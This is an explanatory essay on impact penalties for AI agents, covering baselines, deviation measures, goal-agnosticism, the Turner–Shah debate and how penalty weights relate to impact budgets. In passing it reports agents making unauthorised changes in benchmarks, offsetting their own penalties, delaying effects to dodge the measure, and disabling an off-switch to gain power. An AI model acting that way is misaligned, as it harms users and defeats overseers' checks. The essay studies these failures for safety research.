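# Impact penalties that work for any goal, and how they trade impact against goal achievement

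## What is an impact penalty, and why should it work for any goal?

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's objective so that the agent changes the world less while it pursues its goal. When two ways of doing a task would otherwise score about equally well, the one that changes less of the surroundings scores higher. The idea is part of AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause unintended harm and how to prevent it. Most of the technical work on impact penalties uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

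People discussed low-impact agents informally before the idea was put into mathematics. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *low impact* illustrates it with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose self-replicating broomsticks fill a cauldron and then keep pouring. If the objective includes only a full cauldron, more brooms can only help, since they make it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. A low-impact agent would have a reason to fill the cauldron and do nothing more. In machine learning, the usual starting point is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which set out five research problems about accidents, including "avoiding negative side effects". One of its suggestions was an "impact regularizer", a penalty on change to the environment, and it credited earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents".

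### The agent and its objective

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent observes the current state sₜ, chooses an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a bit over a third as much as an immediate one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The agent's original goal is the reward function that the designer wrote for the task.

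For impact penalties the model needs one more piece, an action that amounts to doing nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define this "noop" action as one with the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step. They then replace the task reward with a penalised one:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ₊₁ is the state that the agent's action led to, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure d calculates how far apart the two states are, and λ is the weight on impact. At λ = 0 the agent pursues only its original goal. As λ grows, the agent gives up more reward to avoid a given amount of change.

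Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues show what the formula is for. In one, an agent has to get from A to B as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If the agent is given only the task reward, it irreversibly breaks both the vase and the eggs. The designer wants it to break the eggs but walk around the vase.

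Suppose the detour round the vase loses the agent 2 points of reward and the omelette is worth 50. A broken vase counts as one unit of impact, as does each of three broken eggs, and each breakage is penalised once. The agent spares the vase if the penalty weight λ is above 2, and it still makes the omelette if λ is below 50/3, or about 16.7. Any weight in between gives the behaviour the designer wanted in both cases. The agent treats the eggs and the vase differently only because of how much reward depends on each breakage, since the formula has no term for whether a breakage was intended or accidental. If the designer had scored the omelette at 5 points, no single weight would work, because λ would have to be both above 2 and below about 1.7.

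The obvious alternative to an impact penalty is a hard constraint. Researchers often use constraints in safe exploration, which deals with the harm an agent can do while it is still learning. Krakovna and colleagues agree that constraints work well if the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but think they are too inflexible as a general criterion. For example, an agent that must never make its starting state unreachable could not break eggs to make an omelette, however much the omelette was worth.

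### Baselines and deviation measures

Krakovna and colleagues' main idea was to treat the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, because each can go wrong in its own way. Researchers still describe the approach in these terms. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises the side-effects literature as penalising deviations from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action. It adds that this baseline is a reference point for measuring impact and is unrelated to how well the designer expects the agent to perform.

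Three baselines come up again and again:

- The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began, s₀.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had acted as it did up to its last action and had done nothing in place of that one.

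The starting state is the simplest baseline, and it works tolerably when only the agent changes the environment. Elsewhere, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, an agent penalised for distance from the initial state would resist every other source of change, including natural processes and other agents. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world to show this problem, a conveyor-belt restaurant in which a hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end of the belt. Eating is irreversible, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the sushi away before the person eats it.

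The inaction baseline removes that incentive, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates a different one. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt. If the agent had done nothing, the belt would have carried the vase to destruction, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent does best to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

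The stepwise version penalizes each action only once, when the agent earns the reward for it, so the agent has no later penalty to offset. But the simple form misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. The fix is to use a model to simulate what follows from acting and from doing nothing, with the agent idle afterwards in both cases, and compare the two futures.

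Measuring impact against inaction assumes that doing nothing is harmless, but sometimes it isn't. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops moving while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Because the comparison is with a crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but concede that it is hard to define one without reference to the task. If designers have to work out a new default for each task, they must redo some of the work that a general penalty was meant to save.

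Choosing a deviation measure is also difficult. A plain distance between states depends heavily on how the designer describes them. Amodei and colleagues note that the description could determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing. Another option is to measure how hard it is to return to the baseline state. In its basic form, this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Later measures account for the size of the damage. Relative reachability averages the loss of access over all states, and attainable utility measures changes in how well the agent could do on a range of other goals.

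### Why designers want one penalty for every goal

A designer can give an agent a negative reward for breaking a vase, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that nobody can list beforehand everything else the agent might damage, such as an electrical socket or the walls. A reward function that mentions one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that maximises it will accept major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on the task. The paper argues that designers write down "perform task X" when they mean something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

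The office robot of 2016 was fictional, but current systems show the same gap between the stated task and the intended one. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 large language models on 201 ordinary office jobs involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change they made against a list of what the user had authorised. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs. They made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the models often guessed instead of asking, such as when they were told to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" and there were two. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, and I think these cases are closer to the broken vase.

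Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, report a much larger gap for coding agents. In one of their tasks the user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, and that does not append the same text again on a second run. The agent meets the last condition by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to touch. Across 150 tasks of this sort, frontier agents completed 95% on average but only 37% without the harm in question. These figures don't show how often such things happen in everyday use. Chen and colleagues made small changes to the wording of existing tasks until an agent both succeeded and did damage, and kept the best of the resulting cases. (The agents in the final test were newer ones that had played no part in the selection.)

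In both benchmarks, the researchers could detect the harm only with a separate list of permitted changes or a separate harm test for each task. Designers hope a general impact penalty would spare them this case-by-case work, though neither benchmark tests one.

A second argument for generality is that side effects are more alike across tasks than the tasks are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot do different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be possible to learn a penalty from many tasks, with its parameters separate from those for the task, and transfer it to a new task. They also expect that a penalty that has produced safe behaviour on one task would be easier to certify on the next.

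The designer may also have got the goal wrong. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #23*, describes the impact measure as a second level of safety, meant to protect people if the attempt to give the AI the right values fails. The designer doesn't know in advance which wrong goal the agent will end up with, so a penalty that works only with well-chosen goals is of little use as a backup. This seems to me the strongest reason to ask for a penalty that works with any goal. It is also the most demanding, because the penalty must work even for goals that no sensible designer would have picked.

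An impact penalty that works for any goal penalises change, which is only a proxy for what people care about, harm to others. Amodei and colleagues note that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. They still argue for penalising change, because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want, so an unplanned disruption is more likely to make things worse than better.

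### Turner's requirement

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner made this hope an explicit requirement, the first in a long list of properties he wanted from an impact measure. (He later withdrew the list as a way of grading measures.) A "goal-agnostic" measure, as he called it, should be "compatible with any original goal" and should work by "trading off impact with goal achievement in a principled, continuous fashion". His example was an agent that maximises reward minus impact, the same form as the penalised objective above with the weight left implicit. His reason was that constraints "seem too rigid for the general case", as the omelette illustrates.

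Three other requirements on the list are that an impact measure be value-agnostic, representation-agnostic and environment-agnostic. The agent can compute a value-agnostic measure without information about what humans value. A representation-agnostic measure gives roughly the same impact for the same actions, however the agent describes the world. An environment-agnostic measure works in any computable environment, so a penalty written by hand for one particular grid of squares would not qualify.

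The goal-agnostic requirement is most easily confused with the value-agnostic one. The "goal" is whatever reward function the agent has, and the "values" belong to people. A designer could train a neural network to recognise the kinds of change that people mind and subtract its output from any task reward. That penalty might be goal-agnostic, but it would depend on human values. Turner ruled out this design because impact measures are useful insofar as value learning may fail, and a measure built on value learning would likely fail along with it.

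Shah thought the list was generally good but doubted that any measure could satisfy all the "agnostic" requirements and still be useful. At a minimum, he wanted the measure to rule out every human extinction scenario while still allowing most of what people used AI for at the time. He gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, and Shah could not see how a measure defined without reference to human values could forbid it in that world and permit it in ours. Turner replied that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for example by shutting it off. This reply doesn't cover a goal that a single unrecoverable defeat would ruin, but Turner thought human goals don't have that form.

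## What does it mean for a penalty to work for any goal?

Turner worded the goal-agnostic requirement in two ways. His list of desired properties asked for a measure "compatible with any original goal". Soon afterwards, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) presented his own measure and changed the entry to "work for any original goal". He ticked this entry for his measure, where a tick meant anything from "probably true" to "provably true". The change matters because a designer can subtract even a useless penalty from any goal, so a penalty can be compatible with every goal without working for any of them.

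The phrase "works for any goal" can mean at least four things:

- Compatibility: the formula for the penalty does not mention the goal, so a designer can subtract it from any reward function.
- Safety: the penalised agent is safe whatever its goal.
- Usefulness: for every reasonable goal, some weight leaves the agent able to do something worthwhile.
- Equal strictness: a given weight restrains the agent to the same degree under every goal.

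Compatibility is easy to achieve. Relative reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, depends only on the current state, the baseline state and a model of how easily the agent can get from each of them to every other state. It does not use the reward function. The goal still affects the size of the penalty by changing what the agent does, but the designer can write the formula before anyone has chosen a task. The same is true of a penalty of one point per pink car, or one that assigns each state a random number. Designers need compatibility to reuse a penalty, but they cannot predict from compatibility alone how the agent will behave.

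### Why no penalty is safe for every goal

The agent evaluates outcomes with the penalised function and has no other objective, so the penalty isn't something "in addition" to what the agent really wants, as Turner points out in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The agent's behaviour therefore depends only on the goal minus the weighted penalty, which can be the same for two different goals.

Suppose the designer has settled on an impact measure d and a weight λ. Take any reward function R, however dangerous, and consider an agent whose goal is R′ = R + λd. Once the designer subtracts the penalty, the agent maximises

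R′ − λd = (R + λd) − λd = R

The penalty has cancelled out, so the agent acts exactly as it would with goal R and no penalty. If the unpenalised agent would cause a disaster, this one will too.

The vase example from the previous section illustrates the cancellation. Breaking the vase saves the agent time worth 2 points and counts as one unit of impact. At λ = 3, the shortcut is worth 2 − 3 = −1 compared with the detour, so the agent takes the detour. If the goal also gives 3 points for each broken vase, the shortcut is worth 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, the same as under the original goal with no penalty, and the agent breaks the vase.

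The argument requires R + λd to be a legitimate goal. It is legitimate when the baseline is the starting state, because d then depends only on the state the agent reaches. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the expected value of d depends only on the current state and the action. The inaction baseline that runs from the start changes with time, so a goal that cancels the penalty must also depend on time. Turner defines goals over whole histories of actions and observations, which allows for all of these cases. Taking "any goal" literally means including R′.

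A larger weight doesn't remove the problem, since for every λ there is an R′ that outweighs the penalty. If the designer already knows that the goal gives 3 points per broken vase, a weight of 6 makes the shortcut worth 2 + 3 − 6 = −1, and the agent spares the vase again. But if the designer has to set the weight before knowing the goal, no weight will work for every possible goal. Someone who wants an impact penalty as a backup against a badly specified goal is in this position.

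No sensible designer would write R + λd on purpose, but milder versions are more plausible because a goal can reward something that correlates with impact. For example, an agent rewarded for each building it demolishes is in effect rewarded for impact, even though d doesn't appear in its goal. If the goal gives c points per unit of impact, the penalty's effective weight is λ − c, and the agent seeks out impact when c is larger than λ.

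### What a limit on the goal restores

Designers can get a guarantee back by restricting the range of the goal. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, every utility function gives a complete history a score between 0 and 1, and doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Under these two assumptions, the agent prefers inaction to any plan whose expected weighted penalty P is greater than 1. Such a plan scores at most 1 on the original goal, so its penalised score is at most 1 − P, which is negative. Inaction scores at least 0 on the original goal and has no penalty, so its penalised score is at least 0.

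The proof makes no other assumption about the goal, so it holds for malicious goals as well as good ones. It shows that the expected measured impact of any plan the agent chooses is at most 1/λ. With a weight of λ = 0.1, for example, the agent never chooses a plan with an expected measured impact of more than ten units.

The cancellation argument no longer works under this restriction. The equation still holds, but R can no longer be just any goal. Suppose a plan has a weighted penalty of 1.5. R′ gives it at most 1, so R gives it at most −0.5, while R gives inaction at least 0. The penalised agent still behaves like an unpenalised agent with goal R, but under R the high-impact plan is now worse than doing nothing.

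The limit has to apply to the agent's total score. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that can earn up to 1 point per step can accumulate 100 points. A plan then needs a total weighted penalty above 100 before the proof rules it out. The threshold is generally the gap between the highest and lowest possible totals, so a goal that gives one point per paperclip, with no upper limit, has no threshold.

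The guarantee also covers less than "safety" suggests, because it applies to expected impact as the agent measures it. A plan with a 1% chance of a weighted penalty of 50, and no penalty otherwise, has an expected penalty of 0.5, so the proof does not exclude it. An agent with a poor model of the world could misjudge its impact. An agent might also find ways to reduce the measured impact without reducing the real effects. Turner lists several, such as delaying an effect until after the period the measure covers, and proposes a separate check on the agent's actions to block them.

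### A penalty that permits nothing

The designer can satisfy the bounded guarantee trivially by giving every plan except inaction a penalty above the threshold. Shah used this to attack Turner's list. Suppose a utility function has a maximum of 1, inaction scores 0, and the penalty is 0 for inaction and 2 for every other policy. The best the agent can do by acting is 1 − 2 = −1, so it does nothing. If someone objects that this penalty doesn't vary with the amount of impact, Shah adds any other impact penalty d, and the agent still does nothing because acting now carries a penalty of 2 + d.

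Shah argued that this penalty met every requirement on the list except the one that the measure be a "natural kind", meaning that it has a crisp and universal idea behind it. He admitted that the penalty arguably failed two others, which require it to be in proportion to an impact's size and irreversibility, but he counted them as met because an agent that never acts never takes the larger or less reversible action.

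Turner replied that the penalty therefore failed to meet the list of requirements, since "natural kind" was one of them. When Shah raised the same objection to Turner's own measure, Turner gave the same answer but added that he was considering a requirement about usefulness. Shah responded that people can disagree about what is natural. Someone could find it natural to call any departure from inaction impactful, he said, but nobody would dispute that a penalty is bad if it stops an agent from doing anything. Shah's argument is stronger, because if the problem with a penalty is that it makes the agent useless, the requirement that excludes it should be about usefulness.

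The flat penalty also fails at smaller weights. At λ = 0.1, the agent loses 0.2 for doing anything. If its best plan scores less than 0.2, it stays idle. If the plan scores more, the agent pursues its goal without restraint, because every plan gets the same penalty. No weight makes it choose a gentler plan over a more destructive one with a higher score.

Lowering the penalty's weight, λ, is a trivial way to make the agent useful, because as λ approaches zero the agent becomes as useful and as dangerous as an unpenalised one. Requiring that some weight leave the agent useful is therefore meaningful only if the same weight also stops it from choosing the harmful plan.

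It is possible to work out when such a weight exists. Suppose inaction has no score and no impact. A useful plan scores u₁ with impact d₁, and a harmful plan scores more, u₂, with a larger impact, d₂. The agent chooses the useful plan when

(u₂ − u₁) / (d₂ − d₁) < λ < u₁ / d₁

Above the lower limit, the harmful plan's extra score isn't worth its extra impact, and below the upper limit, the useful plan is worth doing. Values between the two limits exist exactly when u₁/d₁ is greater than u₂/d₂, which means the useful plan has to give more score per unit of impact than the harmful one.

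For example, suppose the useful plan scores 0.6 and has 2 units of impact, while the harmful plan scores 0.9 and has 10. Any weight between 0.0375 and 0.3 makes the agent choose the useful plan. If the useful plan had 8 units of impact instead, no weight would work, because it would have to be both above 0.15 and below 0.075, and the designer would have to choose between an idle agent and a harmful one.

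Whether a penalty is useful for every reasonable goal therefore depends on the world and the measure as well as on the formula that combines them. Each such goal needs an acceptable plan whose measured impact is low for what the plan achieves. Turner believed that his measure met this condition, and said that nobody had yet found a goal it could not pursue in a low-impact way. The measure did rule out some methods of reaching some goals, but he regarded this as a separate flaw, which would make a goal unreachable only if every method were ruled out. Shah did not find the lack of counterexamples persuasive, because he had often tried and failed to construct one for ideas he still distrusted. He wanted an argument that covered all cases.

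### Objective, safe and useful at once

Shah thought the difficulty went beyond Turner's list. He claimed that no impact measure can be objective (independent of human values), safe (preventing every catastrophic plan), and useful (leaving the agent able to do worthwhile things) all at once.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gave a more everyday example than AlphaGo, a bucket of water that may or may not have sentimental value to somebody. An objective measure gives the same number for spilling the water either way. If the number is high, the agent must avoid spilling water that nobody cares about, and presumably many similar harmless acts, but if it is low, the agent may destroy something precious. Spilling a bucket of water is not a catastrophe, but Shah claims that what people care about also distinguishes some catastrophes from ordinary events.

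Turner answered that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, so a measure can detect them without knowing which goals people have. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, suggested that never causing an instance of extreme suffering, even inside a computer simulation, is a human goal that doesn't fit this pattern. Turner doubted, as he had with Go, that human goals take this absolute form. If they did, he argued, learning of a single such event anywhere in the past would partly ruin the universe for us forever. But he agreed that impact measures do nothing about suffering within an AI's own computations, which he considered a separate problem. This concession is important because it means at least one kind of very bad outcome could have a low measured impact.

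Shah admitted that he hadn't proved his claim. He used it mainly as a challenge, asking for an explanation of why the argument did not apply to each proposed measure. His closest thing to a test case was designing a robot to care for elderly people. He weakly suspected that Turner's measure would either prevent an agent from producing the design or permit some other plan that led to catastrophe, partly because a good enough design could help people build a dangerous general AI.

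Turner thought it too early to call the combination impossible, saying it is often hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it". He had some grounds for caution. He wrote in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that before his proposal, nobody he knew of had been sure a measure could meet even the four "agnostic" requirements. That history shows people had underestimated impact measures, but it doesn't answer the argument about the bucket.

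Turner also expected his agent to be sensitive to human wishes without any explicit information about them. People can switch the agent off, which would change what it can achieve, so the measure penalises actions that make a shutdown more or less likely. The agent would therefore tend to avoid things that people would object to. Shah welcomed this but thought it counted against the claim of objectivity. He said that if the effect were strong, he would describe the proposal as a way of learning human values. Turner replied that his measure needs no value-learning input. This is true of the formula, but the protection would depend on people noticing what the agent does and objecting in time.

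Krakovna came to agree with Shah. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), the host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city. He asked what distinguishes that from effects nobody minds, other than that people care about it. Krakovna answered that a measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful in the way people want.

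She had already proposed a lower standard in 2019, that an impact measure should be easier to design than a full account of human values. Complete independence from those values did not seem very important to her in itself. If she is right, the designer gives up objectivity but keeps goal-agnosticism, and accepts the shared point of failure that Turner wanted to avoid.

### Which effects are necessary for the goal?

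Before Turner wrote his list, Krakovna and colleagues had proposed a criterion that refers directly to the goal. A penalty should apply to an effect if and only if the effect is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. By this test, the agent should be penalized for breaking the vase but not for breaking the eggs, which its objective requires. The criterion rules out Shah's flat penalty, which penalizes every action, including breaking the eggs.

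Turner deliberately left it off his list. He asked what "necessary" could mean when the objective is a reward function, and thought most of the difficulty lay in defining that word. A reward function only ranks some outcomes above others, and usually has no point at which the agent has achieved it and can stop. He suspected that the "unnecessary" effects appear when an agent optimises its reward harder than people would like.

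The vase example supports him. The agent has to reach B as quickly as possible, which, taken literally, requires breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues treat the breakage as avoidable because the agent can reach B without it by taking a little longer, but that assumes the extra time matters less than the vase.

In their formula, an effect is "necessary" if its benefit to the goal exceeds its weighted penalty, so which effects are necessary depends on the weight. A designer could define the word more firmly by setting a target score and calling an effect necessary if the agent cannot reach the target without it. Someone would then have to choose a target for every task, and that choice would determine which effects count as necessary. If the target is the fastest possible time to B, the agent has to break the vase, but if the target is one second slower, it may not have to.

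The two criteria also suit different problems. Krakovna and colleagues' criterion suits a designer who has chosen a good goal but forgotten to specify that the agent shouldn't break the vase. The goal determines which effects are necessary, and the penalty discourages the rest. But if the goal is harmful, the criterion exempts the harmful effects needed to achieve it, such as the flood when an agent's goal is to flood a city. Turner wanted protection in this case. He was willing to let an agent whose goal is to break vases break some, but he wanted a cap on total impact that applied whether or not the goal was good. Any such cap will sometimes block effects that a good goal requires.

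### The same weight on a different reward scale

Equal strictness fails for a simple reason. If a designer doubles every reward, an unpenalised agent behaves exactly as before, because R and 2R rank all policies in the same order. With a fixed impact penalty, the behaviour can change:

2R − λd = 2(R − (λ/2)d)

The 2 outside the brackets doesn't affect the agent's choices, but the weight inside the brackets has halved. More generally, multiplying the reward by any positive number c divides the effective weight by c.

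In the previous section, any weight between 2 and about 16.7 made the agent spare the vase and still cook the omelette. If the designer doubles all the rewards, the range becomes 4 to about 33.3. A weight of 3 then no longer protects the vase, even though doubling the rewards would not change the agent's behavior if there were no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the weight to distinguish intended from unintended effects, so a designer who applies their penalty to a new task also has to check the size of its rewards.

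In standard expected utility theory, an agent's preferences determine its utility function only up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant, so a point of reward has no fixed meaning from one goal to the next. The weight λ is measured in points of reward per unit of impact, so its meaning also changes with the goal. The scale of the impact measure d is arbitrary too, and designers have to fix it separately, because doubling d has the same effect as doubling λ.

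Requiring every goal to run from 0 to 1, as Turner did, deals with the doubling, but two goals with the same range can still respond very differently to the same weight. Suppose an agent incurs a weighted penalty of 0.1 for each paperclip it makes. An agent that scores 1 for its first paperclip and nothing for any more will make one, because it gains 1 and loses 0.1. A second agent's score is the fraction it has completed of a target of one million paperclips. It makes none, because each paperclip would add only a millionth of a point, far less than the penalty.

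Neither agent will choose a plan with a weighted penalty above 1, which here means more than ten paperclips. Under this limit, the first agent completes its task but the second never starts. Bounded goals and a fixed weight set a maximum amount of impact, but they don't ensure that the penalty reduces achievement by a comparable share for every goal. That share depends on how the goal distributes its points between small achievements and large ones.

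### When the measure takes the goal as an input

Attainable utility measures normally track how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner also suggested a special case of his measure in which this set contains only the agent's own goal. The agent would then try to gain utility without changing its ability to gain utility. Turner found the idea elegant and thought it might work.

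A measure like this fails the compatibility test as worded above, because its formula includes the goal. Yet a designer could apply it to any goal without rewriting anything, just as a rule for taking a tenth of someone's income works for any income. Turner's phrase "compatible with any original goal" describes it well enough. It makes sense to call such a measure goal-agnostic if the same formula covers every goal, even though the resulting penalty varies with the goal.

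Using the goal as an input can even be an advantage. Write V_R(s) for the highest expected reward that the agent could still collect from state s under its goal R. The measure compares the agent's actual state with the baseline state s′:

d_R = |V_R(s′) − V_R(s)|

If the designer doubles the reward, V_R doubles too, and so does the penalty. The penalised objective becomes 2(R − λd_R), and the agent behaves as it did before. A measure that ignores the goal cannot adjust in this way. (Dividing d_R by the measured effect of a reference action, as Turner's full proposal does, cancels the adjustment, so that version needs goals with a fixed range.)

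The cancellation argument also becomes harder to apply. To defeat the penalty, someone would need a goal R′ that equals R + λd_R′. Because the penalty now depends on R′, adding a known term to R is no longer enough. Such a goal may exist in some environments, but the earlier construction doesn't guarantee one.

In the vase example, the disadvantage is that the measure doesn't register the broken vase. If the agent's only goal is to reach B, breaking the vase doesn't change how well it can reach B in future, so the measure reflects only the agent's progress towards B. Turner had a different danger in mind, an agent that makes itself much more powerful. Disabling its off-switch could greatly increase what the agent can achieve on its own goal, so the penalty could be large. Impact penalties were originally meant to protect things the goal leaves out, and to do that the measure needs information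 from outside the goal.

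## Does a weighted penalty give a continuous trade-off, and what do limits and strict priorities offer instead?

A constraint can be too rigid, as Krakovna and colleagues showed with the omelette, but it can also be too lax. An agent that may break up to three eggs has no reason to stop at two if the third adds even a hundredth of a point to its score. A penalty gives the agent a reason to spare any egg that would add less to the score than the penalty subtracts, even when the agent is well below the limit.

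So a penalty lets the agent trade impact for reward. Whether this trade-off is continuous, as Turner required, depends on which quantity is supposed to change continuously.

### Four plans and one weight

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A delivery robot has four plans:

| Plan | Reward | Impact | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful route | 6 | 1 | 6 − λ |
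| Middle route | 7 | 2.5 | 7 − 2.5λ |
| Shortcut | 9 | 4 | 9 − 4λ |

The robot picks the plan with the highest penalised score. The shortcut beats the careful route when 9 − 4λ exceeds 6 − λ, which means λ is below 1. The careful route beats doing nothing when λ is below 6. So the robot takes the shortcut at weights below 1, the careful route between 1 and 6, and does nothing above 6.

The best penalised score changes continuously, falling from 9 to 5 as λ rises from 0 to 1, then more slowly until it reaches 0 at λ = 6. But the robot's behaviour changes in jumps. If the designer raises the weight from 0.9 to 1.1, the impact drops from 4 to 1. Raising it further, from 1.1 to 5.9, doesn't change the behaviour, and above 6 the robot stops doing the task.

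No weight makes the robot take the middle route, because that route beats the careful route only if λ is below 2/3 and beats the shortcut only if λ is above 4/3. Yet the middle route is a reasonable plan, since no other route earns at least 7 points with an impact of 2.5 or less. A designer who could tolerate 3 units of impact but not 4 might well want it.

Adding more plans can make the jumps smaller, but only if the task has diminishing returns. Suppose the robot can choose any amount of impact d and earns 10√d points. It then chooses d = 25/λ², which changes smoothly with the weight λ. Suppose instead that d can be anything from 0 to 10 and the reward is d², so each further unit of impact earns more than the last. The robot then chooses 10 if λ is below 10 and 0 if λ is above 10. Many tasks are closer to this second case because most of the reward comes at the end. For example, a half-built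 bridge has already caused a lot of disruption, but nobody can use it yet.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) found a jump of this kind in experiments with small grid worlds. Their agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, which ended the episode. It could then no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals, so the final step had a normalised penalty of exactly 1. With a penalty weight of λ, finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finished at any weight above 1. The default weight in these experiments was 0.67.

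### Budgets and lotteries

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot sets an impact budget of 3 instead of a weight. If the robot has to commit to one plan, the best it can do is the middle route, for 7 points. But it can do better by choosing at random. If it takes the shortcut with probability 2/3 and the careful route with probability 1/3, its expected impact is

2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3

and its expected reward is

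2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 6 = 8

No weight selects the middle route. A fair coin toss between the shortcut and the careful route has the same expected impact as the middle route, 2.5, and an expected reward of 7.5, which is half a point more. The coin toss therefore scores higher than the middle route at any weight, so either the shortcut or the careful route, or both, must also score higher.

Each plan can be drawn as a point on a graph, with impact along the bottom and reward up the side. The lotteries between two plans form the straight line joining their points. Plans with the same penalised score also lie on a straight line, with slope λ. The best plan for a given weight is the first point that a line of that slope touches when lowered from above. The line can only touch the upper outer edge of the set, which here runs from doing nothing to the careful route and on to the shortcut. The middle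 route lies below that edge, so the line can't reach it.

If the designer sets a budget, randomising fills in the dents and makes the trade-off continuous again. The best expected reward for a budget B is 6B for budgets up to 1, 5 + B for budgets between 1 and 4, and 9 for larger budgets. A small change in the budget therefore causes only a small change in expected reward and expected impact.

However, the budget applies only on average. The robot with a budget of 3 takes the shortcut on two trips out of three, each with an impact of 4. This may be fine for a fleet of robots that scuff floors, where the owner cares about the total repair bill. But if real harm starts at 3 units, the robot causes harm on most trips, and the designer needs a limit that applies to every run. Under such a limit, the middle route is the best plan, and no linear penalty will select it, whatever its weight.

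### How a budget corresponds to a weight

A decision problem with such a budget is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward subject to limits on other totals. Turner and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's 1999 work on these processes but did not use the approach, because they did not want to assume that a designer can specify all the relevant constraints. That is a fair objection to a list of forbidden outcomes, but it is weaker against a budget for a general impact measure, since the designer only has to supply one number.

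The geometry of the four plans carries over to these larger problems. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use this quantity, the occupancy measure, in their 2018 work on side effects. If action a in state s has impact d(s, a), the agent's problem is to choose x so as to

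maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ B

Another set of equations, one per state, ensures that the agent acts in a state only as often as it arrives there. The objective and constraints are all linear in x, so standard linear programming can solve the problem. If two occupancy measures are possible, so is any weighted average of them, so the set of achievable trade-offs is convex.

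The agent can carry out such an average without tossing a coin at the start, by taking action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for all actions in s. Some optimal policy chooses at random in at most one state, because a corner solution of a linear program has at most as many positive entries as equations, here one per visited state plus one for the budget.

The link between a budget and a weight is a standard result called duality. For a budget B that the agent is able to meet,

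best reward within B = the minimum, over all λ ≥ 0, of (best penalised score at λ) + λB

With the delivery robot and a budget of 3, the right-hand side is 8.5 at λ = 0.5, 8 at λ = 1, and 10 at λ = 2. The minimum is 8, which is the expected reward from the lottery. The weight that gives this minimum, λ = 1, is the amount of expected reward that one more unit of budget would add. If the robot must commit to one plan instead of using the lottery, the left-hand side is only 7, so the two sides are no longer equal.

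A weight can also be converted into a budget. Any plan that a weight selects is the best plan for a budget equal to that plan's impact, because a plan with more reward and no more impact would have had a higher penalised score.

A weight can still leave the agent's behaviour undetermined. Every budget between 1 and 4 corresponds to the same weight, λ = 1. At that weight the shortcut, the careful route and every lottery between them score 5, so the robot could take the shortcut every time without lowering its score. A designer who wants the lottery that meets a budget of 3 has to specify the budget as well.

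For arbitrary goals, the main advantage of a budget is that the prospect of more reward never lets the agent exceed it. If the designer doubles every reward, the best policy within the budget stays the same and the matching penalty weight doubles. A goal that rewards impact would cancel out a fixed penalty, but under a budget it only makes the agent use the full amount allowed. Unlike the guarantee in the previous section, a budget on expected impact doesn't require goals with a limited range, though it still depends on the agent measuring its impact correctly.

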